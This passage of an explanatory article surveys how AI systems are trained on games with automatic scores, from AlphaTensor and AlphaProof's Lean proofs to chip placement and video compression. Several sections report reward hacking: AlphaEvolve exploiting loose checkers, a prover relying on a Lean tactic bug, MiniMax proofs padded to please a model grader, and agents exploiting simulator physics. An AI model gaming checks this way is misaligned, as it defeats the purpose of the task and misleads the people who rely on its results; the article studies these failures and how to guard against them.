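AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. Previously, the only known way was to apply Strassen's method twice. The researchers also had AlphaTensor search for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, one in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image. They spotted a pattern in its solutions for small sizes, extended it to every size and proved that it works. The resulting method uses about half as many multiplications as earlier ones. The main limitation the researchers name is that a person must choose the allowed coefficients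 in advance, so AlphaTensor could miss a better algorithm that needs others.

### Same game, different score

Fawzi and colleagues then changed only the score. When AlphaTensor reached zero, the environment turned its algorithm into code, timed it on a particular chip and took off points for the running time. The test multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks. The team ran the test on an Nvidia graphics processor and on Google's machine-learning processor, the TPU.

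The resulting algorithms used 49 multiplications, the same as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions. They still ran faster because the software that prepares code for the chip could merge their operations more efficiently. A score that counted every arithmetic operation would have ranked them below Strassen's method. Each was also tuned to its own chip and did less well on the other. Counting multiplications is useful for learning how the amount of computation grows with matrix size, while timing is useful to people who use that particular chip, and the two goals call for different algorithms.

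### Sorting as a game

AlphaDev built programs from assembly instructions, which are basic processor operations such as copying a value or comparing two. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) calls the game AssemblyGame. The position consists of the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after the program runs on a set of test inputs. Each move adds one instruction to the end, and a single wrong instruction can ruin the whole program. The score has one part for correctness, measured by comparing the program's outputs with the sorted lists, and one for speed.

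The tasks were to sort exactly three, four or five numbers, or any list *up to* those lengths. Large sorting routines split a long list into short pieces and call routines like these repeatedly, so small savings add up. For three numbers, the tests cover every unsorted order, a far stronger check than a sample of cases.

Mankowitz and colleagues could score a program's speed by its number of instructions or by how long it took to run. The table gives the number of instructions in the programs AlphaDev produced when it was trained to make them short.

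| Task | AlphaDev | Best human program |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

Program length is a good proxy for speed in the first three tasks because those programs run every instruction every time. But programs for lists of varying length have to branch, skipping some instructions depending on the input. For lists of up to four or five numbers, the researchers found no correlation between program length and speed, so they trained AlphaDev again on measured time. The new programs were about 4% to 6% faster than the human ones.

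Timing a program reliably is difficult. Other work on the same machine can slow a run down but rarely speeds it up, so the team took 1,000 measurements and used the fifth percentile, a value near the fast end. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so part of the network learned to predict running time, and the team measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

One of AlphaDev's discoveries removes an instruction from the standard method for sorting three numbers. At one point, that method computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B.

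The researchers translated the programs for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. The maintainers accepted them after review, making the first change to those routines in over a decade. The new code was up to 70% faster on lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000, where short sorts are a small part of the work. For five numbers, the team submitted a 43-instruction program because it made for faster C++ than the 42-instruction program, which had the best score for length.

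Mankowitz and colleagues also compared AlphaDev with a conventional method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. Starting from nothing, the conventional method did worse, and in the hardest case it searched 31 trillion programs, compared with AlphaDev's 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length sorts and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on the branching programs, where program length was a poor guide to speed and the conventional method was too slow to optimize for measured running time. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest where there is no good program to start from or no score that is quick to compute.

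### What has overtaken these results

Conventional search can also find matrix multiplication algorithms. Deza and colleagues wrote the problem as equations whose unknowns can only be −1, 0 or 1, and gave it to a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that rules out combinations of values that break the equations. On ordinary processors, it found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, which matches the best known. It got no further than 3×3, while AlphaTensor reached 5×5. But a solver can in principle prove that no method uses fewer multiplications, which AlphaTensor cannot do. For 3×3 matrices, mathematicians had shown that at least 19 multiplications are necessary, but nobody knew whether any number from 19 to 22 was enough.

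The next advance on 4×4 matrices came from AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of computer programs and uses a language model to rewrite the best ones. A checker, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program to determine which to rewrite next. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications and needs complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A user of the proof-checking program Lean confirmed the method by expanding its formulas and simplifying them to the standard product.

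*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon gave a version that uses only whole numbers and fractions. Researchers then tried to improve other scores, and the University of Lille's online catalogue of such methods lists a later variant that still uses 48 multiplications but fewer operations in total. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications for ordinary or complex numbers as an unsolved problem.

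The lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is now known to be 9/4, or 2.25. The best upper bound had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024, and in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that 9/4 is achievable. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then reached the same exponent with an explicit list of multiplications applied recursively, like Strassen's. Such a list is in effect a winning play of TensorGame on a larger table than any AlphaTensor trained on. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

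The exponent gives little information about small matrices, however. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the November paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n×n matrices. For 4×4 matrices the minimum is 12, which is too low to help decide between 47 and 48. Maier also expects no effect on practical computing.

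### Loose checkers

AlphaEvolve can work on any problem for which someone can write a checker. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. They usually had it evolve search methods instead of the objects. Each method had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

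The choice of score affected how well the search went. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch gives a near miss no more credit than an arrangement where they are far apart. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to better results more quickly.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the checker instead of solving the problem. Sometimes a condition had to hold everywhere, but the checker tested it only at selected points. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(πx) equals zero at every whole number and is negative everywhere else, so it passes. In other cases, AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model in the set-up.

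Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, writes in a November 2025 blog post (copied at neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding such exploits. His examples are degenerate solutions, which meet the wording of a problem in a trivial way, and solutions that took advantage of scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers. This is reward hacking. It requires no intent, because the system keeps whatever scores well, and a solution that exploits a gap in the checker may score higher than any legitimate one.

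TensorGame had no such gap because it could check exactly whether the table was all zeros. AlphaEvolve's users often have to write a checker for quantities that a computer can only approximate. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says that mathematicians must still design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" and prove that patterns in the tested cases hold in general. Where an exact check is possible, the person setting the problem can require it. For example, Epoch AI's challenge to find a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications allows only exact coefficients, so the checker accepts 1/2 but rejects 0.5.

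## Mathematical proof as a game, and what a proof checker does not check

A computer can check a mathematical proof as exactly as it can check a TensorGame solution, provided someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a language the computer can follow. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's library, Mathlib, is a large collection of definitions and theorems with checked proofs, which new proofs can build on.

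### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user first writes a *formal statement*, which is the theorem in Lean's notation. Lean then displays the *goals*, meaning what is left to prove, and the *hypotheses*, meaning the facts the user may assume. The user types commands called *tactics*, which change the goals and hypotheses, until no goals remain.

For any two claims P and Q, the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P" can be proved in four tactics. The first, `intro`, moves "P and Q" into the hypotheses and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. The second, `constructor`, splits that goal into two, Q and P. The last two tactics prove these goals from the hypothesis, one each. A shorter proof uses `intro` and then `simp`, which simplifies automatically and finishes the proof in one step.

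Behind the display, the tactics build a full record of the argument. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks this record against the rules of logic and accepts or rejects it. Tactics can be large, complicated programs, and an AI system may choose them badly, but at worst, a bad tactic should produce a record that the kernel rejects. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), titles one of his slides in *Lean* "Theorem Proving Is a Game" and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "You have written my favorite computer game."

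### AlphaProof's game

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to play this game through a version of the AlphaZero loop. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines the position as the current goals and hypotheses, and a move as a tactic, which the program writes as a line of text. Lean carries out the tactic and returns either the new position or an error. Each tactic scores −1, and play ends when the program completes a proof or reaches its computing limit.

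When a proof splits, the program has to finish every branch, but AlphaProof counts only the tactics along the longest one. The longer proof above therefore scores −3, for the two opening tactics plus one more, instead of the −4 it would get if every tactic counted. Suppose one way of splitting a theorem leaves two subgoals that need 2 and 8 tactics, and another leaves two that need 5 each. If every tactic counted, including the split, both ways would score −11. Counting only the longest branch, they score −9 and −6, so the program learns to prefer splits into parts of similar difficulty.

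A tactic is free text, so the search can't list every legal move. The network proposes a sample of moves, as AlphaTensor's did, and proposes more at positions the search visits often. When several subgoals are open, the search favours the one that looks hardest, which makes sense because the proof fails if any one of them can't be proved. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can go back to any earlier position, whereas a chess player has to commit to each move.

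To work on one subgoal at a time, the environment fills in the others with a placeholder. A separate run of standard Lean is therefore important at the end, to check the whole proof and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians using Lean accept.

### Eighty million starting positions

Every game of chess starts from the same position, but a proving program needs a new statement for each game, and people had translated relatively few problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate more, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. During the project, it turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, producing several versions of each problem.

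Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the translator's first attempt was right for 60% of the problems overall, but for only a third of the combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement.

Bad translations could still train AlphaProof because its task was to prove *or disprove* each statement. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every positive whole number has some property, and the translator forgets the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if the property fails at 0, the formal statement is false. AlphaProof can disprove it by using 0 as a counterexample, the kernel confirms the disproof, and the network learns from a valid proof. The researchers were training AlphaProof to settle formal statements, so the kernel's check was enough for that purpose,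 however badly a statement matched its source.

Poor statements could still waste computing time, so a scheduling program chose which ones AlphaProof would attempt. It favoured new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It gave low priority to statements AlphaProof always proved or never solved, and dropped those AlphaProof had disproved. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

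Before playing, the network had trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and had learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main training then took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips for 20 days. Producing the translations took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

### Training on one problem

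For the hardest problems, AlphaProof went back to training. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target statement, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then ran its usual learning loop on the variants and the target together, so that it could learn methods needed for the target by working on easier variants. Hubert and colleagues call this *test-time reinforcement learning*.

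They measured how much the extra computing helped on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
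| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With test-time training, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

The same pattern appeared at the 2024 Olympiad, which the system attempted soon after the organisers released the problems. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems but neither of the two combinatorics problems. One of the three was the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

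Human experts had translated the five problems into Lean, so the result measured how well the system could prove formal statements, not how well it could understand the original problems. The contest's independent judges for the system accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether it could solve the formal problems. The translation was hard even for experts, who had not managed to translate one of the combinatorics problems by the end of the first day.

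Some of the problems also required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, before proving it. Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. For one problem, it eliminated 99% of the wrong guesses with at most ten minutes of search on each. The option to disprove statements had also made bad translations useful in training.

### Machine-checked proofs by late 2026

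AlphaProof's result is no longer the best by an AI system. At the 2025 Olympiad, a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. AI systems have since moved from contest problems to research.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, along with Lean versions, on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In September an internal Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was the formalisation. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof himself, and his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), is subtitled "Anthropic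 has beaten me to it".

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper, probably more Lean code than people had written in total until then. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

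### Why the statement needs its own check

The organisations had to certify the statement separately because the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement expresses what a mathematician means by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated-looking statement with a different meaning, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. A user can even redefine the natural numbers, which changes the meaning of a familiar-looking theorem.

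Buzzard suggested four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* sets out how Alpöge's proof meets them:

- **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it, and an isolated rebuild at MIT matched theirs exactly.
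- **Does it prove that statement?** A tool called `comparator` confirmed that it does.
- **Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Every kernel that people tried accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms.

The last question matters because the kernel is itself software, and Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can make a checker accept a false statement. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels guards against this, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

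Other releases need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October. According to the post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, about 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code, but a reader who assumed so would be wrong about one time in eight.

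The kernel also doesn't check whether anyone understands a proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said no human yet fully understands it. For a mathematician whose goal is to understand why primes behave as they do, acceptance by the kernel is a proxy score.

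### An audit of formal statements

Researchers compare proving programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of formal statements, by the share each program proves. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used benchmarks, which exist in 13 released versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs for detecting common mistakes raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the programs also produced a machine-checked certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample showing that a "theorem" was false.

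These counts are not error rates, because many of the versions share problems, so one fault can count several times, and a warning often turns out to be harmless. The certified faults are firmer evidence, but the programs could certify only mechanical mistakes and could not determine whether a statement matched what its author meant.

Many of the warnings came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one also gives 0. As a result, the statement a − b + b = a, which is always true in ordinary arithmetic, is false for Lean's natural numbers. For example, 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3.

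The formal version of one linear algebra textbook problem omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs. Another problem asked for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but its formal version kept only the inequality. In a third problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program could prove the statement without doing any of the intended mathematics.

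Such faults can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified faults that made them impossible to prove, and tested two proving programs, which solved none. After the researchers corrected the statements, one program solved three and the other solved two. The test was small, but it shows how impossible problems can make a program's score understate its ability. ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, had the opposite problem. Some of its formal statements were easier than the originals, and the programs did worse on a corrected version. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, and their effects may partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence that the statements are sound.

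Programs also benefited from faults in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug let a tactic called `apply?` report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a program trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that programs trained this way will find any loophole that raises their reward, and they recommend strict checks during both training and final tests.

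A weak statement can also give a false impression of progress on an open problem. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124, one of hundreds left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy success, like AlphaProof's quick disproofs, can be a sign that the translation is wrong.

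For this reason, AlphaProof's designers let the program learn from millions of doubtful statements but tested it on ones that people had written, after correcting faults in one of the public benchmarks. A program can learn from a proof of the wrong statement, but such a proof doesn't solve the intended problem.

### When another model grades the proof

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and a second AI model can grade such proofs. This avoids translating the problem into Lean and works in subjects that Lean's library, Mathlib, doesn't cover. In 2024 Mathlib lacked so much Olympiad-style geometry that AlphaProof's team could not state many of the questions in Lean. But the grader may accept an invalid proof, an error that Lean's kernel is built to prevent.

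*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested how well several leading models of mid-2026 judge proofs written by other models. At its highest setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. A program trained against a grader that lenient could earn points for many wrong proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found signs that model graders often reward a proof's style or procedure more than its validity.

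The Chinese company MiniMax saw this happen while training its M2 models. A single model graded each proof against a marking scheme, and the scores appeared to keep improving. But MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the share of proofs that scored high in training but low with an independent grader rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

The proofs had changed in ways that suited the grader. Their visible length nearly tripled, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Between 70% and 80% came to use stock features such as numbered "Step" headings and "Verification" sections, and the share opening with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%. At difficult points, some proofs had "it can be shown" in place of an argument. MiniMax calls this reward hacking. It developed gradually as the model's style drifted, so testing the grader before training would not have revealed it.

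For the next series, M3, MiniMax decided that avoiding false acceptances mattered more than the grader's average accuracy. When a wrong proof earns points, training produces more proofs like it. Rejecting a good proof mainly slows learning.

The new grader first uses simple rules to give zero to abnormal answers, such as excessively long ones. A model then rewrites the remaining proofs in a standard format, so that presentation counts for less. Three graders, built from two different models, mark each rewritten proof, some with a marking scheme and some by looking for errors on their own. The final score is the lowest of the three marks. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the proof gets 0.2, not the average of 0.63. A proof can no longer score well just because its style appeals to one grader.

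MiniMax also discarded groups of answers whose scores were nearly the same, because small differences were more likely to be noise than a real preference. The company accepts that the whole arrangement noticeably slows training.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 US Olympiad, both above the human gold-medal threshold. These scores reflect repeated attempts as well as the new grader. For each problem, M3 typically writes 32 proofs, grades them, and repairs or rewrites the best for up to ten rounds before choosing one. It stops early only if at least two proofs receive perfect marks, because a single perfect mark might be a mistake.

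Nvidia's Olympiad system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), relies on the same principle and accepts a proof only if all 16 of its gradings approve it. Wrongly accepting a proof ends the search with a bad answer, while wrongly rejecting one usually just delays it. Requiring only 14 approvals raised the rate of false acceptances from about 1% to 17%, and the search accepted one more incorrect proof for every additional correct one.

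## Practical problems turned into games: video compression, chip layout, racing and regulation

TensorGame and Lean can check exactly whether a play has succeeded. Most practical problems have no such ready test. Packing a crate involves no opponent, wiring a whole chip takes too long to repeat after every trial layout, and much of what people expect of a racing driver isn't in any rule book. Researchers have turned such problems into games by supplying the missing part themselves, and what the program learns depends on how well they supplied it.

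### Competing with one's own past results

In self-play, a program always has an opponent of about its own strength. This matters because a program that wins or loses every game can't tell from the results which of its moves were good. A single-player puzzle has no opponent, but the program can compete against its own past results instead.

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) treats bin packing as a game. The program places a set of boxes one at a time and tries to keep the container that holds them all as small as possible. In the two-dimensional version, the researchers make the boxes by cutting up a 10×10 square, so a perfect packing always exists, with a width and height that add up to 20. The score is 20 divided by the width plus height of the program's container, so a 10×12 container scores 20/22, or 0.91.

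These raw scores make a weak training signal because a perfect packing scores only slightly more than a near miss. Ranked Reward turns each score into a win (+1) or a loss (−1) by comparing it with a threshold, such as the 75th percentile of the last 250 scores. The threshold rises as the program improves, so a packing that scores 0.91 wins when the threshold is 0.87 but loses once the threshold reaches 0.95.

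A coin toss decides ties, because if a tie counted as a win, the program could keep earning +1 without improving. A perfect packing always counts as a win, since no packing can beat it.

With 10 boxes, every version that used a threshold learned faster and performed better in the end than the same algorithm trained on raw scores. A threshold at the 75th percentile worked best in training, while the 50th did best on larger problems of 20 to 50 boxes. A low threshold rewards many mediocre packings, but a high one leaves few wins to learn from. Laterre and colleagues also gave a general-purpose optimisation program five minutes per problem, about as long as their own method took. It found perfect packings for 10 boxes but sometimes had difficulty finding any valid packing when there were more.

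The method has a weakness that two-player games don't have. In Go, both sides play the same game, so the winner probably chose better moves. Two packings usually involve different boxes, so a loss may only mean that the boxes were harder to pack. Laterre and colleagues judged that their puzzles were similar enough in difficulty for this not to matter, but warned that it would matter elsewhere.

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, used MuZero to choose how coarsely a video encoder stores each frame. The choice is a number from 0 to 255, where a lower number keeps more detail but uses more bits, and the video as a whole has a target number of bits per second. These choices need planning. If the first half of a video shows a person talking and the second half a football match, an encoder that uses too many bits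 on the talking will have too few left for the football.

The team first scored the program on picture quality minus a penalty for exceeding the target bitrate, but this was hard to tune because no single penalty suits every video and target. They then compared each attempt with running averages of the program's past quality and overshoot, stored separately for each combination of video and target. The program competes only with its own earlier attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect its score.

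Let P be the quality of a new attempt and O its overshoot, meaning the bits per second above the target (negative if it came in under). P̄ and Ō are the running averages. The return is

sgn(P − P̄) × [1 if O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0, otherwise 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

where sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With a target of 500 kilobits per second, it works as follows:

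- If past attempts averaged 520 and the new one uses 510, the program wins, whatever the picture looks like, because it has reduced its overshoot.
- If past attempts averaged 490 and the new one uses 495, both are within the target, and quality decides.
- If past attempts averaged 490 and the new one uses 505, the program loses, however good the picture is.

The program therefore learns to meet the target first and then to improve the picture. On 3,062 five-second clips, its files were on average 6.28% smaller than those produced by the usual method in libvpx, a widely used encoding library, at the same measured quality. It also kept to the targets better.

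The score was based on the real encoder's output, so a trick that worked only in a simulator would not have raised it. The quality figure is still a proxy, because it is calculated from the squared differences between the pixels of the original and compressed videos, which don't quite capture how good the video looks to a viewer. Mandhane and colleagues note that their method would work with other measures of quality.

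### Chip layout: a dispute over an approximate score

Chip designers can't check their results as quickly. A chip contains large ready-made components called macros, such as blocks of memory, along with hundreds of thousands or millions of tiny ones called standard cells. The positions of the macros affect how long the wires are, how much power the chip uses and whether signals arrive on time. But designers can get accurate figures for these only by running software that places every cell and routes every wire, which takes far too long to repeat for every trial layout in training.

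Google researchers turned macro placement into a game with a rougher score. The program places one macro per move, at the centre of a square on a grid. After the last macro, a simpler procedure positions the standard cells in clusters, and the environment calculates a cost:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × congestion + 0.5 × density

All three terms are quick estimates. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring will be, and density measures how crowded the components are. For one layout that Google published, the terms are 0.098, 0.868 and 0.511, which gives a cost of 0.79. The program's score is the cost with a minus sign, and it earns nothing until the layout is complete. (These weights are the ones Google engineers recommended to outside testers. The default in Google's released code counts density fully.)

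*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) compared a program's layouts for four sections of a chip with those of human experts. The program took under six hours, while the experts could take weeks. In all four, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in the program's layout than in the human one. Other measures were more mixed. In the second section, the program's layout used 6% less wire, but the total lateness of all its signals was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the human layout. In 2021 the team published the method in *Nature* and claimed that its layouts were as good as or better than human ones in all key measures. Google later named it AlphaChip and used it in several generations of its TPU chips.

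Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the results on publicly available designs and reported in 2023 that the method did not beat established ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the test was unfair because the San Diego team had not let the program practise on other chips first, had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and had stopped training too early. They compared skipping the practice to judging AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. They also objected that the test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, much older than the sub-7-nanometre processes Google designs for.

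The San Diego team repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) and reached the same conclusion. The researchers started from a network that Google had trained on 20 of its own chip sections and released. They used 256 processes to collect training data, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. A journal accepted the final version of the paper in December 2025.

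They tested three designs in each of three manufacturing processes, nine cases in all. Simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them, reached a lower cost than Google's program in six cases and used less wire in seven. Google's program had less total signal lateness in six. A commercial tool from Cadence used the least wire in eight. The table gives the results for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor, at 45 nanometres.

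| Method | Cost (the program's score) | Final wire length | Total signal lateness | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's program, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| RePlAce (academic tool) | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.3 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | under 12 hours' work |

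On this design, the human layout had the worst cost but the best timing, and simulated annealing had the best cost and the worst timing. Searching harder for a low cost would not necessarily produce a better chip.

Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly with 30 of the program's layouts for a single 7-nanometre design. They compared the layouts' ranking by cost with their ranking by measurements of the finished chip, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no agreement beyond chance. The coefficient was 0.40 for wire length, which means the two rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs of layouts, and 0.32 for power. It was 0.05 and 0.09 for the two timing measures, so the cost was almost no help in predicting whether signals would arrive on time.

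Goldie and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this test. They noted that its correlations were weak but mostly positive, and that training scores often relate only loosely to the real aim, as when a language model learns by predicting the next word. They also objected that the test had left out layouts that scored badly. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to weaken a correlation, and the new test left them out too. But late in training the program is choosing among layouts that are all fairly good, so the score needs to be accurate enough to distinguish between them.

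Google's own evidence comes from chips that outsiders can't examine. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and then 25 of the program's layouts in successive TPU generations. They also describe a 2020 study in which Google's engineers ranked layouts for 20 sections without knowing where each came from. The program beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is evidence that the method suits Google's chips, since the company has good reason not to put inferior layouts into its own processors, but it doesn't show how the program compares with today's tools on anyone else's designs.

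Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues invented the method, and they note that Igor Markov, a prominent critic, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also note that he co-wrote one of the two evaluations he reviewed in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. *Nature* reopened its review of the original paper and in 2024 let it stand, with an addendum. Communications of the ACM, which had published Markov's critique, asked Google for results on public test designs, but Google did not supply them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. On the evidence anyone can check, conventional tools are better and need far less computing, and only results from Google on public designs could do much to change that conclusion.

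### Simulators with bugs

Everyone involved knows that the score for a chip layout is a rough estimate. A simulator can also contain mistakes its designers haven't noticed, and a program that plays millions of games has many chances to find them.

OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in an environment with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports up to six successive strategies, each a response to the one before. The players earned no reward for touching objects, so any use of them came from the competition. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build a shelter from the objects. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and climb in.

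Later the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and "surf" the box across the floor to the shelter. The simulator let a seeker on top of a box move and take the box with it, which a person trying to walk on a real crate can't do.

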